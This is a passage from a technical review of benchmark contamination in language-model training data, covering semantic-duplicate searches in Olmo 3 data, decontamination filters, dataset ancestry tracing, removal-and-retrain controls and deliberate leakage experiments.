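| WizardLM-Evol-Instruct | a model | MMLU | 75 of 14,042 | 0.5% |
| FLAN CoT | existing research tasks | MMLU | 76 of 14,042 | 0.5% |
| MATH training set | mathematics problems | MATH test set | 79 of 5,000 | 1.6% |

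These results don't suggest that synthetic data generally leak more than public data. One synthetic set and one public set matched almost the same number of MMLU questions. The MATH benchmark's own training set contains rewordings of its test questions. For example, one training problem is to count the three-digit numbers divisible by 11, and one test problem is to count the three-digit multiples of 11.

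A match doesn't show how the overlap arose. HumanEval includes a task to add up the numbers from 1 to n, and CodeAlpaca contains the same task in other words. The OpenAI model that wrote CodeAlpaca may have reproduced the HumanEval task from its training data, or it may have produced a common textbook exercise. The origin makes little difference when explaining a score gain, since the fine-tuned model is trained on the task either way.

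The count also depends on the definition of a duplicate. Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K training question and a test question that describe the same relations between three people's ages, with different names and numbers. They left open whether this is leakage. Xin's reviewers treated problems with changed numbers as different problems. The pair would probably count as a duplicate under the broader definition that Spiesberger and colleagues use for semantic duplicates.

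### Semantic duplicates in the Olmo 3 data

Spiesberger and colleagues ran the largest of these searches, on about 260 gigabytes of text. It covered a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from later training stages, including SFT. For each test problem, they took the 100 most similar texts from each of five datasets and had a Gemini model judge each pairing of problem and text. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked the pairs the first had flagged.

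A search of the training data found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming tasks. The share grows with the depth of the search, and was about 90% for MBPP and 28.4% for CodeForces when only the closest matches were checked. These figures cover pretraining and later stages together, so they are not leakage rates for SFT data alone.

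Nothing in the data closely resembled the MuSR murder mysteries, and a manual review found no duplicates. But Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which its developers had reported scores. The developers have since corrected the error. A careful team can therefore miss even word-for-word copies if it doesn't run its filter on every dataset and benchmark.

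To measure the judge's errors, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand. The first judge flagged at least 96% of the pairs in which both texts set the same task. But when the training task was broader than the test task, it missed 30.4% of the pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs.

Because the judge misses real duplicates and the search stops at 100 texts per dataset, Spiesberger and colleagues call their rates lower bounds. However, false alarms push the other way, and they add up when a judge reads many pairs for each test problem. If it reads m pairs and wrongly flags a share f of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is

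1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

With 500 pairs and a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 78%, slightly more than the whole CodeForces figure. The first judge flagged none of the 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs in the hand-labelled sample, but 23 pairs are too few to distinguish a rate of 0.3% from zero. The second check should have removed many false alarms, though it is unclear how many. The CodeForces figure could therefore be too high or too low. The MBPP figure is more reliable, because about 40% of the most similar texts were duplicates, far more than false alarms could explain.

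Spiesberger and colleagues then reproduced the filters that developers have published and ran them on the confirmed pairs:

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram match | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

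No single filter removed more than about 6.5% of the pairs. This is partly because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data for shared wording, which would have removed some of the easiest matches before the search began. The broad definition of a duplicate also contributed. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs, the two texts describe different problems that the same algorithm solves, and a filter for wording cannot detect that similarity.

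### What developers remove today

Many developers still rely on shared wording to find test items in training data. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, gives an unusually exact rule. The filter takes about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each test item and drops a training example if it contains at least half of that item's phrases. The filter removed 4,187 examples from an SFT mixture of about 9 million, or roughly 0.05%.

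*K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents open models, searches its training data for runs of eight tokens shared with test items and removes any document with a match. The highest match rate, 0.026% of documents, was in the SFT reasoning data. A reworded question can easily avoid sharing eight tokens in a row with the original, so the low rate is weak evidence that the data contains few paraphrased test items. The paper also scans the data for questions from 208 benchmarks but removes matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. A team that reuses the data and tests on one of the other 190 could still have test items in its training set.

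NVIDIA used a model judge to decide which examples to remove from the post-training data of its Nemotron 3.5 models. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the total, of which 14,793 were SFT samples. The removed samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, 6.0% of those checked, from 22 of the 30 benchmarks.

Results from one method on each source are more useful for comparing datasets. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes another family of open models, reports such results. Its filter removed 1.36% of the examples from OASST1, the human-written OpenAssistant conversations, and 0.76% from a synthetic Magpie set. The table doesn't separate real duplicates from false matches, so this difference doesn't show that the human set leaks more. The filter removed 17.41% of one multilingual set, and the developers attribute most of those removals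 to false matches.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* reports no shared run of 13 tokens between its training tasks and the tests. A looser search for similar wording produced 190 candidate pairs, and a review of their meaning found no contamination. Because the review covered only pairs with similar wording, it might have missed a thoroughly reworded duplicate.

A benchmark can influence training data without leaving matching text. For its procurement model, *IndustryLLM* (2026) removed exact copies of the benchmark's items but used the model's errors on that benchmark to decide what data to make next. The paper therefore treats the benchmark as a development test, not a blind one.

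### Two percentages for the same leak

Nemotron's 0.09% and 6.0% describe the same removals. The first is a share of training examples and the second a share of test questions, so they answer different questions. If d of N training examples match c of M test items, the two rates are

d/N and c/M.

Yang and colleagues found matches in CodeAlpaca for 21 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, which is 12.8% of the benchmark. CodeAlpaca contains about 20,000 examples, so if each match is a different training example, the same overlap is only 0.1% of CodeAlpaca. CodeAlpaca's 12.8% and *K2-Horizon*'s 0.026% have different denominators, so the almost 500-fold difference between them does not show how much worse CodeAlpaca was.

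Adding clean data lowers d/N without removing any leaked questions. Adding 180,000 unrelated examples to CodeAlpaca would reduce the share of matching examples from 0.1% to 0.01%, but the share of HumanEval tasks with a match would stay at 12.8%. Conversely, thousands of versions of one test question can raise d/N while adding only one item to the count in c/M. c/M is usually more relevant for explaining a lead on a benchmark, because it gives the part of the score that direct exposure could affect. The number of copies per item also matters, since a model may learn more from ten versions of a question than from one.

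### Tracing where a dataset came from

A dataset can also inherit test items from the datasets used to build it. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that traces this ancestry. The system starts with a dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and collects the papers, code pages and blog posts it leads to. The agents list the datasets used to build the original, leaving out those only mentioned or used for testing. The system then repeats the process for each source, and people check the links that the agents identified with low confidence. Starting from 83 popular datasets, it found 430 datasets with 971 links between them.

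Li and colleagues followed the links from benchmarks to training sets and then counted exact copies of the test items. Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics problems, appears in several of them:

| Training set | Omni-MATH problems found | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-Preview | 3,502 of 4,406 | 79.48% |
| Big-Math-RL-Verified | 2,554 of 4,406 | 57.97% |
| Caco-1.3M | 1,672 of 4,406 | 37.95% |
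| AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | 1,275 of 4,406 | 28.94% |

DeepScaleR-Preview and Big-Math-RL-Verified took problems directly from Omni-MATH. Caco-1.3M got them indirectly, by using those two datasets as sources. The 1,672 problems make up more than a third of Omni-MATH but, if each appears once, only about 0.13% of Caco's 1.3 million examples.

In the same study, Li and colleagues report that 46.48% of the training examples in open-instruct-v1 are redundant. This dataset includes Self-Instruct data both directly and through Alpaca. The figure is easy to mistake for a leakage rate, but it does not measure overlap with test items.

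A link in a dataset's ancestry justifies a search for test items but does not prove leakage. For example, Li and colleagues trace the small LIMO dataset back to Omni-MATH through DeepScaleR-Preview, but give no leakage rate for LIMO. Tracing ancestry also depends on what dataset makers document, and no document would record that a teacher model had reproduced a test question from memory. A synthetic set that a model wrote without source data could therefore contain test items even if its ancestry shows no link to a benchmark. Leakage would be easier to find in a public set with well-documented sources.

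The sources a dataset was built from also affect how to read the *OpenDataArena* leaderboard, which uses both Omni-MATH and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench's developers add new problems over time so that models can be tested on problems they weren't trained on, but the DeepCoder-Preview dataset includes problems from version 5, which the leaderboard uses. Li and colleagues found 89 of 101 test problems in DeepCoder-Preview and 45 in AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, which was built partly from DeepCoder-Preview. When used to fine-tune Qwen2.5, AM-Thinking ranked first in mathematics and third in code, with gains of 37.7 and 18.5 points over the base model.

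*OpenDataArena* credits AM-Thinking's results to the breadth and diversity of its sources, but the copied problems could also have contributed. LiveCodeBench is one of four code benchmarks that the paper lists. If the average weights them equally, turning every copied problem from wrong to right would add roughly 44.6/4, or about 11 points. Omni-MATH is one of nine mathematics benchmarks, so the same calculation gives 28.9/9, or about 3 points. Direct exposure to these copies could explain a large part of the gain in code but only a small part of the gain in mathematics. These are upper limits for the known copies, and they leave out paraphrases, copies of other benchmarks and any wider benefit from practising similar problems.

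### Auditing both arms by one method

The makers of the synthetic dataset may report no 13-gram overlap with the test items, while the makers of the public dataset report matches found by a model judge. Because these checks use different methods, the team cannot tell from them which dataset has more leakage. The team should run its own search on the exact examples each model trained on, using the same embedding model, number of candidates per test item and definition of a duplicate for both.

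Synthetic responses are often much longer than public ones, so they have more chances to share an ordinary phrase with a test item, which can bias the search results. Comparing test questions with training instructions first, then searching the responses separately, makes the results easier to interpret. The responses need searching too, because a worked solution can expose a test problem even when its instruction looks unrelated.

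The judge should see the pairs from both arms in random order, without knowing which arm they came from. People should then label a sample from each arm, including some pairs that the judge rejected. Suppose that the judge flags a share h of true duplicates and a share f of other pairs. If it flags a share o of all candidates, the estimated share of true duplicates is

p = (o − f) / (h − f).

With h = 85% and f = 5%, the correction lowers the flagged share from 12% to 8.75% in the synthetic arm and from 7% to 2.5% in the public arm. The synthetic arm's share is then 3.5 times the public arm's, up from about 1.7 times before the correction. If the labels show that h or f differs between the arms, each arm needs its own values.

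The most useful result is a list of which test items have a duplicate in which arm. In the running example, the synthetic set contains duplicates of 100 of the 1,000 items. Suppose that the public set contains duplicates of 40:

| | Duplicate in the public set | No duplicate in the public set |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate in the synthetic set | 25 items | 75 items |
| No duplicate in the synthetic set | 15 items | 885 items |

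Exposure is most likely to favour the synthetic arm on the 75 items found only in the synthetic set, and the public arm on the 15 found only in the public set. On the 25 shared items, the effect may roughly cancel out unless one set has more copies or better answers. A team that searched only the synthetic set would have counted all 100 items found there as favouring the synthetic arm.

### Why overlap is not yet an effect on scores

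A model may have been able to solve an item before it saw the duplicate, or it may have trained on the duplicate without learning from it. ZebraLogic is an example of how loosely overlap and scores can be connected. Olmo 3's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the training stage whose data contained at least 49.5% of the test puzzles, so the model still got about two thirds of the puzzles wrong. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused this rise, but the score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, where they found no duplicates.

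Comparing a model's accuracy on items with and without duplicates can also mislead, because the two groups may differ in difficulty. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates. A model would therefore tend to score higher on the problems with duplicates even if it had never seen the duplicates.

Comparing the two arms on the same items removes this difference in difficulty. If the synthetic arm's lead is much larger on the duplicated items than on the rest, as in the running example, there is good reason to suspect leakage. But the synthetic set may also contain more ordinary training examples on the same topics, which would help even without the duplicates. If the team had removed the duplicates before training, the synthetic arm might have answered 60 of the 100 items correctly, or 90.

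## Removing suspect examples and training again

The team can measure how much the flagged examples raised the benchmark score by training again without them. It trains one model on the full set, a second with the flagged examples removed, and a third with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed instead, matched to the flagged ones in topic and length. The effect of the flagged examples is the third model's score minus the second's.

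### Why the team needs a random removal

Comparing only the first two models would mix the effect of the flagged examples with the effect of having less data. Weck and Serra (2023), in *Data leakage in cross-modal retrieval training*, separated the two for a model that finds sound recordings from written descriptions. Of its 23,085 training files, 1,388 duplicated or overlapped with evaluation recordings. The table shows how often the model ranked the right recording first:

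| Training files | All test recordings (%) | The 648 with a duplicate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 31.3 | 52.2 |
| Without the duplicates | 26.6 | 21.6 |
| Without as many random files (average of three draws) | 30.0 | 50.0 |

Removing the duplicates lowered the overall score by 4.7 points, but 1.3 points of that came from having fewer files, so the effect of the duplicates was 3.4 points. If the test set is half of the 9,894 files outside the training set, the 648 recordings are 13% of it. A 28-point difference on those recordings would change the overall score by 3.7 points, enough to account for the whole effect.

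The random removals may have included some duplicates, which would explain why they lowered the score on the duplicated recordings by about two points. It is better to draw them only from unflagged examples, and to make several draws because the effect of random removal can vary. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), an image-classification study of wrong labels, removing random examples changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points.

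Near-copies make it harder to match the random removal to the removal of flagged examples. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) found that accuracy depended on the number of distinct groups of training images, and that adding near-copies did not help. If 300 flagged examples are versions of only 20 exercises, removing 300 unrelated examples takes away much more variety than removing the flagged ones. The random removal should therefore also take out whole groups of near-copies.

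### Treating both arms

Removing data lowers scores more for some datasets than for others, so each arm needs its own random-removal control. *MegaScience* (Fan, Wang and Liu, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on science instruction sets and on random subsets of them. Dropping about 60% of NaturalReasoning or Nemotron-Science lowered the average over 14 benchmarks by 0.1 points or less, while dropping 54% of TextbookReasoning lowered it by 2.2 points.

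Suppose that the team in the running example removes 300 flagged examples from the synthetic set and 60 from the public set, and gets these invented scores:

| | Full set | Flagged removed | Random removed | Effect of flagged examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic arm | 66.0 | 62.5 | 65.5 | 3.0 |
| Public arm | 60.0 | 59.0 | 59.8 | 0.8 |
| Lead | 6.0 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 |

The flagged examples account for 2.2 points of the lead, and the other 3.5 points remain after they are removed. If the team had cleaned only the synthetic set, the lead would have shrunk to 2.5 points (62.5 against 60.0), and leakage would have seemed to explain more than half of the original lead.

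The 2.2-point estimate combines four scores, each averaged over three seeds. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between seeds, its standard error is 1.73 points, so the true value could be zero. Scoring the items with duplicates separately makes the effect easier to detect. If the synthetic arm's three-point effect comes entirely from those 100 items, it is a 30-point effect on them.

### Pruning phi-1's exercises

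Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, ran an early removal experiment on phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter programming model from Microsoft. They fine-tuned its base model on about 880,000 short Python exercises written by GPT-3.5, which raised its HumanEval score from 29% to 50.6%. The exercises, like HumanEval problems, involve writing a function from its description, so leakage or familiarity with the task could have produced much of the gain.

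A search for shared runs of 13 words matched four HumanEval problems, all by coincidence. Gunasekar and colleagues then looked for similar programs, using embeddings and syntax trees. A syntax tree records the structure of a program but not its comments or variable names. For example, one exercise is to find the two closest holes on a line, and a HumanEval problem is to find the two closest numbers in a list. Their descriptions differ, but their solutions' syntax trees match completely.

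They removed exercises at four thresholds for the tree match, retrained the model each time, and scored HumanEval problems with and without a similar exercise separately. Converting their percentages into numbers of problems gives this table:

| Threshold | Exercises removed | Score after retraining | Solved, with a similar exercise | Solved, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 42,500 (5%) | 50.6% | 58 → 53 of 71 | 25 → 30 of 93 |
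| 0.90 | not given | 45.1% | 59 → 48 of 93 | 24 → 26 of 71 |
| 0.85 | not given | 46.3% | 66 → 56 of 106 | 17 → 20 of 58 |
| 0.80 | 354,000 (40%) | 45.1% | 69 → 61 of 116 | 14 → 13 of 48 |

At the 0.95 threshold, the total did not change because the model stopped solving five problems that had a similar exercise and started solving five that did not. At the other thresholds, nearly all the losses were also on problems with a similar exercise. A general shortage of data would probably have hurt performance on both groups of problems.

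Gunasekar and colleagues do not report a run in which they removed an equal number of exercises at random. They argue that contamination did not cause phi-1's high score because every retrained model still beat StarCoder, a model 12 times larger that scored 41.5%. But beating StarCoder does not show how much the similar exercises contributed. At the 0.95 threshold, phi-1 before pruning solved 17 more problems than StarCoder among those with a similar exercise and two fewer among the rest. Even after the heaviest pruning, its lead came entirely from problems that had a match before pruning. However, these problems were also easier for StarCoder, and phi-1 may be relatively better at easy problems.

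The total score fell by at most nine problems, or 5.5 points, which could be chance on a test as small as HumanEval. About three quarters of the gain from fine-tuning remained after the heaviest pruning. This is good evidence that close matches did not produce most of the gain, but the remaining exercises still had HumanEval's format, so they could have taught the model that format as well as programming skill.

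LMSYS (2023), the research group behind Chatbot Arena, later cited an example from phi-1's own report of synthetic data containing close variants of test items that n-gram searches miss. Maini recounts Susan Zhang's criticism that the next model, phi-1.5, solved mathematics problems in a benchmark's usual format but failed when the format changed slightly. Zhang suspected that the model had been trained on benchmark data, and its developers responded to the claims. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which covers a later model in the series, describes a filter based on 13-grams and 7-grams. This filter would probably miss the exercise about the holes.

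### Removal from science instruction data

Fan and colleagues ran a removal experiment on four instruction sets. They had a model judge compare each training question with the five most similar test questions, and removed it if the judge considered any of them a paraphrase. They then retrained Qwen2.5-7B:

| Dataset | Questions removed | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCP-116K | 19,000 | 55.31 | 53.68 |
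| Nemotron-Science | 164,000 | 56.60 | 56.15 |
| TextbookReasoning | 77,000 | 58.57 | 58.33 |
| NaturalReasoning | 66,000 | 57.13 | 57.44 |

They read the three falls as confirmation that the judge had found contaminated examples, but they did not remove equal numbers of random questions for comparison. In their own subset experiment on TextbookReasoning, removing 354,000 random questions lowered the score by 2.2 points, so removing 77,000 could easily lower it by 0.24 without any leakage. The fall on Nemotron-Science is harder to attribute to the smaller dataset, since removing 274,000 random questions from the cleaned set lowered the score by only 0.11 points, but a new training seed could produce a change of 0.45. SCP-116K had the largest fall and is the most likely case of leakage, though it has no random subset for comparison.

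Some of the removed questions were probably not duplicates. The judge flagged 27% of Nemotron-Science, and with five comparisons per question, a false-alarm rate of 6% per comparison would alone produce that share.

### When a fall means lost practice

A score can fall because the model lost useful training examples that were not test items. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares two runs of 100 billion tokens in a late stage of pretraining, with and without decontaminated data. Decontamination substantially lowered scores on some benchmarks, including the reading test DROP. But the filter also searched for questions from the benchmarks' training splits, and for DROP it removed over 60,000 training examples. *Olmo 3* therefore notes that scores may have fallen because the model memorized less or because it lost examples resembling the test.

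An experiment on images shows how large this second effect can be. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) retrained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, after removing 8.3 million of about 201 million training images that were unusually similar to a test set of sketches. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Only 3.1% of the sketches had near-duplicates in the larger collection that the training images came from, so removing near-duplicates can explain at most 3.1 of the 5.4 points. Most of the remaining drop probably came from losing other sketches of the same kinds of object.

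This is why the randomly removed examples should match the flagged ones in topic. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could discard the half of their collection least similar to a test set with little loss of accuracy. Likewise, if the flagged examples are all arithmetic problems and the random ones are mostly emails and poems, only the model trained without the flagged examples loses arithmetic practice. The team would then count the value of that practice as leakage. Removing unflagged arithmetic problems of similar difficulty and length makes the comparison fairer, though no match will be perfect.

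### When an unchanged score hides leakage

If the score doesn't change after retraining, that can rule out leakage only from the examples that the search found. Even the model judge in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* caught only 87.5% of one group of planted contaminated samples and 79.1% of another. Misses matter more when a test item has several duplicates, because the model may still learn the item from any one that remains. If a search finds 80% of duplicates and an item has five, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, assuming that the misses are independent.

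Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found a similar result in pretraining. They collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first half, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40% of the passages. Some of these had near-duplicates or shorter fragments left in the data, while others were predictable patterns such as counting. A stricter filter that also deleted partial matches reduced the share to about 1%.

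Leaked items can also fail to raise a score. *Olmo 3* found that GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model trained on the cleaned data scored higher on it, probably because the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test. An unchanged score after removing flagged examples therefore suggests that they had little effect on the score, but it does not show whether they contained test items.

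Removing suspect examples from the fine-tuning data does not remove leakage already in the base model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the base model MiMo-V2.5-Base answered one HumanEval problem and then reproduced the next one in the benchmark. The paper puts HumanEval leakage at 73.8% for that model and 96.3% for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. For a model built on either, pruning the fine-tuning exercises could not show that its HumanEval score is free of leakage. A search for duplicates also fails to remove benchmark-adjacent data, a problem that *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* says standard decontamination misses.

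### Splitting unprompted text by similarity

Alemohammad and colleagues tested the role of similarity by splitting a synthetic corpus in two. The corpus was plain text, not instruction data. Base models generated it from only a start-of-text token, without a prompt or topic. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 5 million tokens of its own output for 40 epochs. For comparison, they trained it on 5 million tokens from Common Corpus, a public text collection.

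Training Qwen on its own text improved its scores on reasoning, mathematics and code, while training it on Common Corpus did not improve its GSM8K score and steadily lowered its HumanEval score. The largest GSM8K gain came early, from text sampled at a temperature of 1.25, and then faded. The same procedure did not improve LLaMA-3.2-1B's mathematics scores and lowered its HumanEval score. LLaMA improved only on multiple-choice tests, where Common Corpus often helped as much or more.

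To check for leakage, Alemohammad and colleagues removed text that shared an 8-gram with a test item. They then split the temperature-1.25 corpus by each sample's highest cosine similarity to any GSM8K question, with a threshold of 0.35. Models trained on each part improved by almost the same amount on GSM8K, so the more similar text was not necessary for the gain.

The split is weaker evidence about duplicates. In Xin's search of mathematics data, most pairs flagged at a threshold of even 0.80 were different problems, although embedding models score similarity on different scales. The part above 0.35 may therefore contain no duplicates, in which case its equal gain shows only that loosely related text was no better than unrelated text. The upper part was also a small share of the corpus, so the two parts may have differed greatly in size. The lower part could still contain some test material,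 because samples ran to 1,024 tokens and a short reworded problem might barely change the embedding of a long text. A teacher that writes exercises on request is also more likely to imitate a benchmark than a small model writing without a prompt.

### Matching the text to the model

Alemohammad and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on text from other models. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved most when trained on its own text, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B. Text from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model with a different training recipe, helped less, and text from LLaMA-3.2-1B often did harm. Qwen's text was not better in general, because LLaMA improved no more with Qwen's text than with its own, and did worse with Qwen's text on two tests. The result also didn't depend on how predictable the text was. At a temperature of 1.25, Qwen's own text and LLaMA's were almost equally predictable to Qwen on average,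 but only Qwen's own text improved its reasoning.

They conclude that the value of synthetic text depends on how well its source matches the model that trains on it. They treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only a few models and did not measure how the texts changed the model's parameters. They also argue that self-training works by strengthening existing abilities, not by rehearsing memorized text. In a separate experiment, Pythia-6.9B gained about 2.5 points on the harder ARC questions, while the number of pretraining passages it could reproduce fell from about 540 to 34. This makes rehearsal a less likely explanation for Pythia's gain, but Qwen's mathematics gains may still have drawn on benchmark material from its pretraining.

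If the hypothesis also holds for instruction data, a synthetic set could produce higher scores than a public one because its teacher model is closely related to the base model. Removing duplicates would not eliminate this advantage, even though the data might be no better for other models. The team could test this by repeating the comparison on a base model from a different family, with the same examples removed.

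## Training on leaked or test-like items on purpose

A search can show how many test items have duplicates in the synthetic set, but not how much those duplicates raised the score. Retraining without them can estimate this, but only for the duplicates that the search found. Some researchers avoid both problems by starting with clean data and adding leaked items themselves. They then know which items the model trained on and how many copies of each. They can also pick the items at random, so that leaked and unleaked items are equally difficult on average.

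The usual design has two training sets of equal size. One is clean, and in the other, duplicates of test items replace some of the clean examples. The researchers split the benchmark in half, add duplicates of one half only (the seen items), and test both models on the seen half, the unseen half and a control benchmark. Let G be the leaked model's score minus the clean model's. Then

G_seen = (G_seen − G_unseen) + (G_unseen − G_control) + G_control.

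The extra gain on seen items over unseen items corresponds to exposure to those particular items. The extra gain on unseen items over the control benchmark corresponds to familiarity with the benchmark they come from. The gain on the control benchmark is skill that carries over. If a leaked model gains 15 points on seen items, 10 on unseen items and 2 on the control, then 5 points come from exposure, 8 from familiarity and 2 from skill.

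Comparing the halves still requires the clean model, because one half may be harder than the other. When Spiesberger and colleagues split the 250 MuSR murder mysteries, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 90.4% on one half and 92.8% on the other.

### Reworded test items

In an early experiment with deliberate leakage, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on reworded test items from MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The models then matched GPT-4's scores on those benchmarks. Since the rewordings can get past an n-gram filter, a developer who relied on one could have reported these scores in good faith. Yang and colleagues conclude that rewordings count as contamination and that developers should remove them. However, they tested the models only on items whose rewordings were in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models also improved on the rest of the benchmark.

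Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, included unseen items. They were developing a way to suppress the effects of leakage at test time, and needed leaked models to try it on. They mixed benchmark questions into OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, and trained clean models on the same number of examples from OpenOrca alone. The table shows accuracy for the clean and leaked models when each leaked question appeared three times:

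| Model | Benchmark | Leaked items (%) | Paraphrases of leaked items (%) | Unseen items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | TruthfulQA | 47.4 → 98.6 | 46.7 → 98.1 | 45.2 → 92.8 |
| Mistral | TruthfulQA | 28.7 → 97.6 | 24.9 → 97.1 | 26.9 → 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | TruthfulQA | 55.5 → 97.6 | 53.1 → 95.2 | 57.2 → 88.5 |
| Llama 3 | MMLU | 57.6 → 92.1 | 56.5 → 90.1 | 54.9 → 66.9 |
| Mistral | MMLU | 45.1 → 89.2 | 43.4 → 87.5 | 40.6 → 47.5 |
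| Qwen2.5 | MMLU | 67.0 → 90.5 | 67.1 → 87.2 | 67.3 → 74.4 |

These models trained on the original wording and did almost as well on paraphrases, so they had not just memorized strings of words. On unseen items, they gained 31 to 59 points on TruthfulQA but only 7 to 12 on MMLU. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and its correct answers may follow a pattern a model can learn, such as rejecting the popular belief. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and learning the answer to a law question helps little with chemistry. The effect of leakage on the rest of a benchmark therefore depends heavily on how similar its questions are.

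### Mysteries, logic puzzles and short programs

Spiesberger and colleagues used three benchmarks, each with a control. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been instruction-tuned, on duplicates of half of each benchmark. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters instead of the whole model, and sampled eight answers to each test question.

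The researchers made different kinds of semantic duplicate for each benchmark. A program had generated each MuSR mystery from a tree of facts about two suspects. The closest duplicates kept the tree and told a new story, while the most distant ones also changed all the facts about the innocent suspect's means, motive and opportunity. In ZebraLogic puzzles, the solver works out from a list of clues who has which drink, pet and so on. The researchers reworded these puzzles, shuffled the clues, or swapped categories, such as colours for shapes. For MBPP, they had Claude Opus 4.5 reword each task and write alternative Python solutions.

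The control benchmarks were TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles, for MuSR; the harder ARC science questions for ZebraLogic; and HumanEval for MBPP. The table shows the main results, with one baseline for both halves of each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Training data | Seen half (%) | Unseen half (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | No fine-tuning | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
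| | New story, same facts | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| | New story, innocent suspect's facts changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| | Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | No fine-tuning | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Shuffled, categories swapped and reworded | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| | Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
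| MBPP | No fine-tuning | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, the model gained about 20 points on both halves, so it had learned a way of solving these mysteries and not just their answers. Much of the gain probably came from Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the reasoning in the training examples and scores 91.6% on MuSR itself. The fine-tuned model came close to that score, but it reached only about 82% when the reasoning came from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%.

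The control used to test whether this is shallow generalization was weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard to reveal an improvement. The standard error was also 3.3 points, enough to hide a gain of several points. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that the flat score is weak evidence and recommend a control from the same field on which the model scores well above chance. Accuracy on six other tests, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande, changed by at most 1.4 points, but none of them involves solving a long mystery.

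Training on similar but non-duplicate texts did not help much on any benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that a shared topic does not explain the gains. MBPP is a fair test of this because the training data contained many similar programming tasks, but MuSR is a poor one because the closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and none was a mystery like those in MuSR.

On ZebraLogic, training on duplicates didn't always raise the score. Exact copies helped, but rewording the puzzles removed most of the benefit. Combining all three changes lowered accuracy by more than eight points, possibly because it moved the puzzles and the teacher's reasoning too far from the test. The results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3's earlier training data contained about half of ZebraLogic, so the model had already trained on many of the "unseen" puzzles.

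Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP items raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. This gain does not fit the definition of shallow generalization. Claude Opus 4.5 had instructions to make each new solution structurally different and to explain every line in a comment, so these examples may have taught more about programming than copies of the benchmark did. But HumanEval also asks for short Python functions, so the gain could come from familiarity with that kind of exercise. Chance may also have contributed. The 11.7-point difference has a standard error of about 5.4 points if the two scores are treated as independent, and it was the most striking of 14 comparisons on control benchmarks.

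### Replacing 500 of 10,000 examples

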